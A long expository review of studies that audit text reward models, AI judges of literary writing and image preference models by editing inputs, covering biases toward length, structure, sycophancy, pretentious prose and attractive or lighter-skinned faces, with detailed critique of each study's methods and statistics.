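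Here the objection changes what the result means but doesn't make it less worrying. A reward model that picks the vague version has preferred the worse answer, so it has failed to respond to quality, whatever the cause. The cause is harder to establish because, in the example the study prints, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is in paragraphs. These reward models pick structured answers about 90% of the time, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. Testing vague and specific answers in both layouts would separate the two effects.

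The effect of jargon on quality depends on the reader. The instruction asked for wording suited to a technically proficient audience, but the judges were online workers. A cardiologist might not mind reading that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The effect of length is uncertain because a longer answer can also add information. The study's sample verbose answer adds that the exercise should last 30 minutes a day, which could be padding or useful advice, depending on the reader. The objection is weakest for structure, because the same sentences can appear with or without numbering.

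Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change quality on purpose. They use a language model to raise or lower one real merit of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and train the reward model to prefer the better version. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, because neither answers it. This teaches the reward model that other differences between the answers shouldn't count by themselves.

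### Rewritten answers as training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewriting to correct their reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed the attribute, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

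| Attribute | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Only the gains for jargon and vagueness are clearly more than noise. In the new pairs, the attribute always appears in the losing answer, so a reward model can learn to punish it, when the researchers wanted the model to ignore it. This may be why the results for structure and sycophancy went the wrong way. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test rewrites from the same instructions, so part of the gain may be specific to GPT-4o's way of being vague.

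*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers to decide how much weight each training pair gets. Simple rules strip headings, filler and overconfident phrases from the preferred answer, and the partly trained reward model scores it again. If the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one shrinks a lot, the model was probably relying on those features, and the pair gets less weight. For example, if the lead falls from 1.2 points to 0.7, the weight drops from 1 to 0.5. If the lead turns negative, the pair gets an extra penalty, but no weight goes below 0.1. The procedure repeats throughout training because the model's weaknesses change as it learns.

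For a reward model with 4 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0%, and on pairs with matching styles from 74.4% to 78.2%. The second gain suggests that the model got better at detecting errors and did not just learn to penalize rich formatting. Adding the edited pairs as extra training examples gave slightly worse results than using them only to set weights. That doesn't contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues, who added a flaw to the rejected answer, whereas these edits remove surface features from the preferred one. One weakness of the rules is that, for ordinary chat, an edited answer passes the check if it shares 55% of its tokens with the original, so it can lose a good deal of meaning and still pass.

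Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a reward model and a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The researchers prove that scores on a fixed set of answers are not enough to tell whether a bias has gone or moved elsewhere. To find out, a developer has to train a chatbot with the corrected reward model and examine its behavior. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed reported the necessary evidence.

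### What persists in newer reward models

Developers of recent reward models have tried hard to remove length bias, and some seem to have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one old reward model and four recent ones on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or rewritten to be wordier (477 words).

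| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is concise | Picks the correct answer when it is verbose | Correlation of score with length in RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

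The old model's scores didn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and simply rose with length. The recent models gave correct answers lower scores when they were wordy. Yet in the last column, which covers answers that nobody had rewritten, longer answers tended to score higher with all five models. That column alone would suggest that every model is biased toward length, but longer answers in the benchmark may just be better, or may belong to prompts that attract higher scores. The rewriting test is also imperfect, because the researchers rewrote each answer once, with a fairly weak model, and any mistakes it introduced would have lowered the scores of the verbose versions. Shortening those versions again, as RATE does, would show how much of the drop comes from length.

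Hedging is a more consistent problem. When a correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. All five also responded to the writing styles of particular language models, though only weakly, with an average correlation of around 0.1.

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used correct answers as the standard, so that a bias people share would still show up. They kept only questions that a reward model got right without a user's suggestion, then added a wrong one. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A Skywork-V2 model did best, but AllenAI's recent model, at 58%, was nearly as bad as the old one. The researchers could reduce the length and hedging biases by finding the direction in a model's internal activity associated with each bias and subtracting it. This method did not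 fix sycophancy, because the reward models that stopped agreeing with mistaken users also became less likely to agree with users who were right.

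## AI judges of literary writing: inflated, degraded and matched texts

Stories have no answer key, so testing whether a judge recognises good writing requires another standard of quality. In 1921 two American educationists, Allan Abbott and Marion Trabue, used authorship. They gave readers a poem with three spoiled versions and counted the poet's own version as the right choice. One spoiled version was more sentimental than the original, one was more prosaic, and one had a clumsier metre. Their test assumes that altering a good work makes it worse, as do tests that use spoiled copies of paintings.

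Because each altered version has one known fault, readers' mistakes show which faults they notice and which they like. Suppose a class picks the original 25% of the time, the sentimental version 55%, and the other two 10% each. Guessing would produce the same score, but these readers are clearly noticing flat wording and bad metre, and they like sentiment. A tester who recorded only the number of right answers would miss this.

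### Inflating a plain scene

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, made a plain text more and more pretentious and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality. The original had three short sentences, in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. Heilig added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were close to nonsense, such as "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, the models consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. Heilig repeated the tests many times, on models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest when the story appeared in March 2026.

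The Star gives no ratings, so the size of the effect is unclear. The starting text, three flat sentences about a man in the rain, is not good literature either, and a person asked about "literary quality" might reasonably rate an overwrought attempt above no attempt. The result would be more damaging if the models also preferred nonsense to a well-written version of the scene.

Heilig's extreme versions differ from the plain one in vocabulary, subject, imagery, grammar and coherence. A factorial design could separate the effects of coherence and vocabulary. Suppose a judge gives the plain scene 4 points and a coherent, ornate version 7. When the tester scrambles the words of each, the plain version drops to 2 but the ornate one stays at 7. This judge can detect nonsense in plain prose, but ornate words stop it from lowering the score.

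Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The models might also have picked up the phrases from his published work. Either way, testers can't assume that a model has never seen published stimuli. They would avoid the problem by drawing new words from the same categories for each test.

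The Star also reports that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's evaluation of it. This is harder to excuse as a matter of taste, because a meaningless sentence doesn't make an argument better or worse.

Henry Shevlin, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, agreed that such phrases can disrupt an AI's judgement but doubted that people are "so very different". Heilig's versions could test this directly if people rated them too, but the evidence from other studies is indirect. *Technologies of Literature* notes a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports* in which non-expert readers generally preferred AI poems in the style of canonical poets to the poets' own work. This suggests that people's taste can differ from literary reputation, but not that they like nonsense. Oppenheimer found that readers thought less of writers who used needlessly complicated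 words, which is evidence against Shevlin's suggestion.

Even if people share this weakness for purple prose, it may have larger consequences in an AI judge than in a human reader, who has much less influence. Heilig found in his tests that when models judge other models' work, such effects could pass from one version to the next.

### Spoiling famous passages

*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) took the opposite approach, starting with passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. Moëll wrote six degraded versions of each passage by hand. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs. Moëll also ran the test once with Alibaba's QwQ model.

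| Edit | Average loss with DeepSeek R1 | Loss with QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary: common synonyms replace unusual words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery: metaphors and sensory details removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm: short, uniform sentences replace varied ones | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice: neutral prose replaces the author's manner | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure: simpler sentences and fragments replace complex ones | 2.78 | 3.20 |
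| All five edits combined | 5.64 | 3.80 |

DeepSeek R1 gave the originals 9 or 10 points and the fully spoiled versions between 2 and 5, so it clearly responded to something the edits damaged. QwQ's figures are less reliable. They come from a single run, in which the voice edit to Fitzgerald's passage failed, and all five edits together oddly lowered the scores less than the voice edit alone.

Moëll concludes that these judges are much more sensitive to structure than to vocabulary. But the edits differ in size. Changing "spiteful" to "mean" alters one word, while breaking up complex sentences can alter most of a passage. A fairer comparison would first ask readers how much each edit changed the text. The rhythm and structure edits also overlap, since both cut up long sentences. The voice edit changes several things at once. In *Beloved*, Morrison's "124 was spiteful" becomes a statement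 that the house was haunted and had a "malevolent presence". This removes the personification and gives away the mystery, and "malevolent" is a fancier word than any in the original sentence.

The averages also depend heavily on single authors. Simplifying the structure lowered the score of Fitzgerald's passage by 6.2 points, while the other four passages lost an average of about 1.9. The voice edit lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points but Orwell's by only 0.4, and without Woolf the average loss falls from 2.3 to about 1.5. With five different authors, the voice edit could easily have caused a larger average loss than the structure edit. The small loss from simpler vocabulary is more reliable because it holds for every author.

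Repeating the test showed that DeepSeek R1's scores were stable, and it also corrected a mistake from the first run. In that run, the combined edit lowered the score slightly more than the five separate edits added together, which suggested that the faults made one another worse. Over five more runs, the separate losses added up to 8.1 points, but the combined loss was only 5.6. Moëll attributes this to the limits of the scale, since a score near the bottom can't fall much further.

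However, repeating the runs doesn't increase the number of passages tested. Moëll's significance tests treat the 25 scores for each edit, from five runs on each of five passages, as separate observations, which gives p-values as low as 0.00000006. If each passage counts once, the lowest p-value the same two-sided test can produce is 0.0625. The results are therefore good evidence of how DeepSeek R1 scores these five passages, but little evidence of how it would score others.

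### Did the judge recognise the book?

DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Moëll searched this reasoning for signs that the model recognized the 30 texts it had rated in an earlier part of the study, which ranged from celebrated novels to anonymous forum posts. The model named the author or work for four of the five literary passages and two of the five pieces of prestigious journalism, but for none of the other 20 texts. The four literary passages it named averaged 9.5 points, and the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8.

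Moëll argues that recognition can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that rewarded only famous passages would have given the spoiled versions high scores too. That holds only if the judge still recognised them. The opening of *Beloved* is easy to identify after a few synonym swaps, but all five edits together turn it into "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." The edits that best hide the source may also lower the score most, so a judge that rewarded fame alone could produce a similar pattern.

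Two of the model's comments suggest that it still recognised some of the altered passages. It wrote that the neutral version of Woolf "loses the intimate, psychological immediacy that defines the style", and that García Márquez's "essential narrative magic survives even crude simplification". A reader who didn't know the original could hardly say what the altered text had lost. The model may have been comparing each version with a memorised original, and some of the drop in scores may be a penalty for departing from it.

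To test for recognition, Moëll wrote five new passages in the manner of Morrison, García Márquez, Woolf, Ishiguro and Baldwin, with new characters and settings. The imitations averaged 7.8 points over five runs, compared with 9.3 for the originals. Moëll acknowledges that the imitations are worse than the originals, so the 1.5-point gap combines a real difference in quality with any bonus for fame. The imitations' scores also varied widely, from 9.0 for Morrison to 5.8 for Ishiguro, so they depended on more than whether the judge recognized the source.

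A better test would apply the same edits to passages by accomplished but little-known writers, which Moëll's suggestion for future work would allow. If simpler vocabulary lowered scores by 0.4 points for famous passages and 1.5 for obscure ones, recognition must have protected the famous ones. Whether this is a fault depends on the judge's purpose. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) points out that literary scholars have long held that a text's meaning depends partly on who readers think wrote it. But a judge meant to assess new writing can't rely on reputation.

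DeepSeek R1 often praised "precise vocabulary" in its written reasoning, but replacing the precise words barely lowered its scores, so its stated reasons are a poor guide to what determined them. The small effect of vocabulary seems to conflict with Heilig's result, but the two experiments used different models and very different changes. Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" alters a text much less than turning a rainy street into a haemorrhaging corpus, and Heilig's plain scene had no famous author to keep its score high.

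### Pairs with no error to find

Heilig and Moëll both created differences in quality by editing. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses selected pairs of separately written texts. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs and is meant to test taste with correctness and length held equal.

Two creative writing teachers drafted assignments in 51 categories, including poems, scripts, advertisements and eulogies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. Twenty language models then wrote five texts for each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts because they had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish.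 A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no confound such as a large difference in length.

The researchers tested seven reward models. Four were standard models that output only a score, and three were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
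|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard models averaged 52.7% across both languages. Fourteen LLM judges, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, averaged 53.9%. The three generative reward models averaged 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese, and the best of them scored 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues compare that top score, rather than the generative models' average, with the averages of the other two groups, and conclude that judging taste may require explicit reasoning.

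The evidence that reasoning helps is weak even apart from this. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B also reasons before it answers and is about the same size as the best model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, yet it scored 25 points lower in English. Among the LLM judges, those built for reasoning did no better than the others. Something else, perhaps its training data, must explain the best model's lead. The paper is also inconsistent about this model's score, because its discussion gives 62.5% as the best result for a reward model in both languages. Someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on the 81.8% figure.

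The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B are also suspiciously similar. The two models have identical accuracies, to a tenth of a percentage point, in seven of the benchmark's eight genres, and differ by exactly one point in the eighth. The first is a small model for judging mathematics and the second is a general model almost four times the size, so a copying error is much more likely than a coincidence. If one row is wrong, so are the average for standard models and part of the evidence for the researchers' claim that larger models do no better.

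### Were the pairs really matched?

The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts cause much of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. The lengths of the preferred texts also vary three times as much. Ying and colleagues read this variety as a mark of creativity, but it also leaves length as a confound. They don't report how often the preferred text was the longer one, so readers can't tell how much of any model's accuracy could be matched by always picking the longer text.

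Layout may have the opposite effect. Under the scoring guide, annotators give only 1 point to writing that follows a rigid template, such as one with a subheading on every paragraph. If many of the rejected texts have headings, a reward model that favours structured text could detect the better writing and still score the worse text higher for its layout. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B behaved much like this on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, and its 53% on the English pairs here could have a similar cause. Removing the headings from both texts and scoring them again would show whether it does.

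The labels are also less reliable than the selection rules make them seem. Requiring two of three annotators to agree excludes a pair only when annotators give its texts equal scores, because if each annotator prefers one text, at least two always agree. The required one-point gap removes more of the doubtful cases. Still, the English labels reflect the taste of four people who were trained for eight hours on the same guide, and the benchmark would be easier to interpret if new readers had also judged the pairs.

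### What a score near 50% can mean

Many of the models were not guessing, even though the average was near 50%. On 1,200 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 47% and 53% in 95 tests out of 100. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, and Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, 68.7%. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, which is too low for guessing. Like the young children who preferred the paintings by other children and animals, o3 could tell the texts apart and tended to choose the ones that annotators had rated lower.

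A single model's preferences can also cancel out across genres. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and their average was about 32%. Several of the same judges scored around 70% on English poetry. But every judge saw the same few scripts, so a handful of unusual pairs could have lowered all the script scores.

Ying and colleagues take such swings between genres as a sign that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, but some of the swings may only reflect small samples. The most extreme example they give is AceMath-7B's 18.2% accuracy on Chinese poetry. Twenty of the 21 accuracies in that genre are multiples of 1/11 (18.2% is 2 out of 11), so the genre seems to contain only 11 pairs, although the researchers state a minimum of 20 per category. A model guessing at random would get two or fewer of 11 pairs right about 3% of the time, so one such result among 21 models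 is unremarkable.

Unreliable labels could also push every model's score towards 50%, but they can't explain these results if the 81.8% figure is correct. Suppose the labels match what most readers would choose in 82% of pairs. A judge that always agreed with most readers would then score 82%. One that scored 54% would agree with them in only about 56% of pairs, assuming its mistakes are independent of the annotators'. The labels contain something that a model can predict, which could be literary quality, length or the habits of the four annotators.

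LitBench, which Daniel Fein and colleagues published in 2025, pairs stories from Reddit and treats the one with more upvotes as better. The best ready-made LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. Reward models that the researchers trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%, whether they were standard or generative. This is more evidence that judging stories doesn't require explicit reasoning, since a standard reward model can learn a community's taste when its training data contain it.

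The higher scores don't show that models judge Reddit stories better than the texts in WritingPreferenceBench. Ying and colleagues object that upvotes mix preference with popularity and timing, since an early post gets more readers. The trained models also had an advantage because they learned from the same community that supplied the test. But Reddit votes represent many more readers than four annotators do. A researcher could combine both benchmarks' strengths by asking many readers to compare stories without seeing votes, authors or dates.

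### Newer judges

Newer judges agree more closely with people, at least on some tasks, and they do well when the criterion is definite. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), LLM judges looked for contradictions in long generated stories. To mark one, a judge had to identify the earlier fact and the later claim, and explain why they could not both be true. The majority verdict of three judges matched human labels 85.7% of the time on a sample of 120 stories.

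Ratings of story quality are less consistent, among both people and models. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared AI judges with three human annotators on 200 retold stories. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of the three annotators' ratings, while a typical annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two. Still, Gemini seems to predict the group's opinion about as well as a single annotator does. Two smaller models built specially for evaluation had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30.

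In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026), people and LLM judges both ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the top two for interactive storytelling, but disagreed about the models below them. Large differences in quality are easier to agree on than small ones, so a judge that can pick the best storytellers may still be unreliable for choosing between two similar drafts. None of these studies used stories matched for length or style, so if people and judges both favour longer stories, for instance, that shared preference raises their agreement.

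*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) examined one possible shortcut, the preference for predictable text that Wataoka and colleagues found in older judges. GPT-5's stories were less predictable than those of the older GPT-4o, with an average perplexity of 16.3 compared with 9.5, as measured with one of the models used as judges. That judge still preferred GPT-5's stories, which counts against predictability as the main reason for its choices. The result doesn't rule out a weaker bias that the newer model's better writing outweighed, because the two sets of stories differed in much more than perplexity. For example, GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average. Heilig's nonsense was also highly unpredictable and still scored well, so some judges may treat surprising words as a sign of quality in literary writing.

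## Image preference models: graded edits to photographs

Software can change one property of a photograph by a known amount while leaving most of the pixels unchanged, whereas rewriting a text answer changes many words at once. Two audits of image preference models used such edits on faces. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) changed the lightness of people's skin. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) changed facial features one at a time.

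Four models appear in much of this research. LAION-Aesthetics, from the non-profit LAION, predicts how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained PickScore on more than half a million choices by people who had generated pictures from their own prompts. *ImageReward* (2023) presents a model of the same name, trained on rankings by annotators who first rated each picture for fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt. HPS v2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), was trained on comparisons of images that included photographs and pictures from nine generators.

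### Seven versions of each face

To isolate the effect of skin tone, Xu shifted the lightness of the skin in each picture by −15, −10, −5, 0, +5, +10 or +15 units, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Comparing scores for photographs of light-skinned and dark-skinned people wouldn't isolate it, because those photographs also differ in lighting, pose and background. The starting pictures were 54 faces generated with Stable Diffusion XL and 210 photographs of real people. For models that need a prompt, Xu used "a photo".

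Plotting the change in score against the size of the edit gives a *dose-response curve*. The test uses several doses in both directions because a tester who only lightened the skin and saw the score fall might conclude that the model prefers dark skin, when darkening might have lowered the score too.

Xu summarises each curve with two numbers. The *fidelity index* measures how far scores fall on both sides of the original, and the *asymmetry* measures whether one direction does better than the other. A simplified version uses only the two largest edits, with Δ for the change in score:

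$$\text{penalty for change} = -\frac{\Delta(-15) + \Delta(+15)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{preference for lighter skin} = \Delta(+15) - \Delta(-15)$$

If darkening lowers a score by 0.10 and lightening lowers it by 0.06, the penalty is 0.08 and the preference for lighter skin is 0.04. If darkening raises the score by 0.10 and lightening lowers it by 0.10, the penalty is zero and the preference is −0.20, so the model scores darker skin higher.

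| Model | Fidelity index, generated faces | Fidelity index, photographs | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.005 | 0.074 | −0.211 | 0.032 |
| PickScore | 0.256 | 0.088 | −0.051 | −0.008 |
| ImageReward | −0.019 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| HPS v2 | 0.0013 | −0.0008 | −0.0027 | 0.0022 |

On generated faces, LAION-Aesthetics seemed to strongly prefer darker skin. When Xu used it to pick the best of four versions, the chosen faces were darker than random picks by about one step on a six-step scale of skin tones. On photographs, the preference reversed and was less than a sixth as strong, and the shift in best-of-four choices disappeared. Any change to the skin tone in the original photograph lowered the average score. The curve is an inverted U, like Berlyne's curve for complexity, but it peaks at the unedited photograph.

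As in the complexity studies, an average curve can peak at a point where few individual curves do. Finding the edit level at which each photograph scored highest would show whether most of them scored highest unedited.

PickScore also penalised changes in both directions, on generated faces as well as photographs. Of the other two models, ImageReward had a penalty on photographs too small to distinguish from zero, and HPS v2 slightly favoured the altered photographs.

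HPS v2's asymmetry of 0.0022 is small but not negligible compared with the spread of scores from the closely related HPS v2.1. When Mannering and colleagues used HPS v2.1 to score pictures generated from a single prompt, the standard deviation was only about 0.01 to 0.02. Xu calls HPS v2's response negligible because its fidelity index is about 90 times smaller than that of LAION-Aesthetics, but the two models use different scales. In Xu's best-of-four test, HPS v2 picked darker versions of generated faces and lighter versions of real ones, which supports the finding that results from generated faces don't transfer to photographs.

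The reason for the difference is unclear. Xu attributes it to Stable Diffusion XL changing the lighting and composition along with the skin tone. That would distort comparisons between generated faces, but here Xu compared each edited face with its own original. Perhaps the generator lights faces too brightly, so darkening them makes them look more natural. The two sets may also have differed in framing or sharpness.

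### The placebo edit

A model that penalises a change in skin lightness may be responding to skin specifically or to any visible edit. To distinguish these, Xu made a placebo edit that shifted the lightness of everything except the skin in the same 210 photographs. The penalty for this edit was 0.81 times the skin penalty for LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. So the penalty doesn't seem to be specific to skin.

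However, the ratio for LAION-Aesthetics could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.19. Lightening the background and darkening the skin both change the contrast between a face and its surroundings, so a model that responds to contrast would react to both edits. Shifting the lightness of the whole picture would avoid this problem.

Xu added two other placebos, blurring the photograph and rotating its colours. LAION-Aesthetics penalised both, and penalised blur about six times as much as the change in skin. PickScore penalised the colour change but gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores. ImageReward penalised blur but favoured altered colours, and HPS v2 favoured every kind of edit. "Fidelity preference" therefore describes LAION-Aesthetics well, PickScore partially, and ImageReward and HPS v2 poorly.

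Even a symmetrical curve would not show that a model treats people equally. A model could score photographs of white people half a point higher than those of Black people and still score each person's unedited photograph highest of its seven versions. Xu acknowledges that changing skin lightness leaves hair texture and face shape unchanged, so the experiment can't measure racial bias as a whole.

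Xu checked whether the curves differed between seven racial groups, with 30 photographs in each. For LAION-Aesthetics, a test of all seven groups together showed no reliable difference. The largest of the 21 pairwise differences had a p-value of 0.014, but 21 comparisons should produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. Only HPS v2's differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

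### Why the method failed for body shape

Xu also squeezed or stretched the torso in 54 generated pictures to between 80% and 120% of its original width. LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and ImageReward again scored the originals higher, but Xu rejected the experiment as a test of body-shape bias because stretching a torso distorts the picture, and scores correlated with the amount of distortion (−0.40) but not with the measured body width (0.00).

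The second correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the width measurement barely responded to the stretching. Xu was still right to reject the test, because if every change in width adds distortion, testing more pictures won't separate a preference for a certain body from a dislike of distorted pictures. Xu concludes that an attribute suits this method only if an editor can change it without altering the composition or leaving artefacts, and can measure the result. Photographing people of different builds in the same clothes and pose would avoid the distortion but bring back the differences between people.

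### Ranking attractive faces as better pictures

Mannering and colleagues first asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference". They told participants that an AI had generated every face, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. After ranking the faces, participants rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each one was.

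The hidden photographs let the researchers compare two real faces from the same set, neither of which could contain a generator's mistakes. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were told to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger for aesthetic preference (one-sided p = 0.028), but a two-sided test would give about 0.056, so that difference needs to be replicated. Familiar faces did not rank reliably higher, so fame is an unlikely explanation.

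The photographs may still have differed in quality. None carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but attractive celebrities may have had better lighting, make-up or photographers. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

The researchers next used these choices to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, photographs and generated faces. When they used the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set, the generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When they paired the more attractive photographs with the less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by only 12 points.

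The two selections are not symmetric, because average attractiveness ratings differed by 34 points in the first and 10 in the second. A straight line through the two results puts generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness. Participants may therefore not have seen the photographs as better pictures, which weakens the claim that attractiveness overrode a difference in fidelity. The standard error of 0.6 points is also misleadingly small, because it comes from replaying the same people's choices in 10,000 random orders and doesn't account for how much another 47 people might have differed. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as a demonstration of a weakness, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

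### Editing forty facial attributes

To see whether preference models share this bias, the researchers edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and rebuilds it with chosen changes. They varied 40 attributes of each portrait, such as hair colour and "attractive", at four random strengths each, which gave 16,000 pictures. The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and the strength of the "attractive" edit. It includes MPS and HPSv3, two other models trained on human preferences, and CLIP, an image-text matching network that several preference models build on.

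| Model | Correlation with "attractive" edit | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy make-up (−0.33) |

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less biased because its annotators' instructions emphasised fidelity. That would fit their experiment with human raters, but ImageReward also differs in its architecture and training images.

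An "attractive" edit probably changes more than attractiveness. The software learns the edit from labelled photographs, so it may add features that often accompany the label, such as youth, make-up or smooth skin. PickScore's scores also rose with edits for "young" (0.56), "oval face" (0.55) and "wearing lipstick" (0.51), which may partly overlap with "attractive". The researchers acknowledge that the edit may change other attributes and image quality.

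The other 39 edits work somewhat like Xu's placebos. They used the same software and range of strengths, so general damage from editing can't explain why "attractive" came first for four models. The "attractive" edit could still have come first because it also smooths the skin or sharpens the eyes. As a manipulation check, a tester could ask people to rate the edited faces for age, make-up and sharpness as well as attractiveness. If the faces also looked younger, the tester could add an edit that restores their apparent age and score them again.

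As a second check, the researchers scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, which they chose because its training data include many real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in each of two datasets. Editing artefacts can't explain that result, but differences in lighting and make-up between the photographs might.

### Matched identities

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how preference models score people of different races, which neither audit shows. It uses sets of generated pictures that show people of different races and genders in otherwise similar scenes. HPS and ImageReward tended to rank pictures of white people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described someone as "dishonest". The pictures in a set can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so the researchers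 don't consider them strict counterfactuals. They rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race because estimates of it depended heavily on lighting and it ignores features such as hair texture.

The researchers also tested what happens when a preference model guides a generator. A generator builds a picture from random noise, and a program can adjust the noise step by step to raise the picture's score. The researchers started with pictures of people of different races, using prompts that mentioned only an occupation and its setting. Of the people a classifier first labelled non-white, it labelled 89% white after optimisation with HPS and 76% white after optimisation with ImageReward. When the researchers optimised for lower scores, the people mostly stayed non-white, which suggests that the generators were not simply returning to their usual output. The classifier is a weakness of the test,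 because it assigned race by similarity to average portraits and might have responded to changes in lighting or style.

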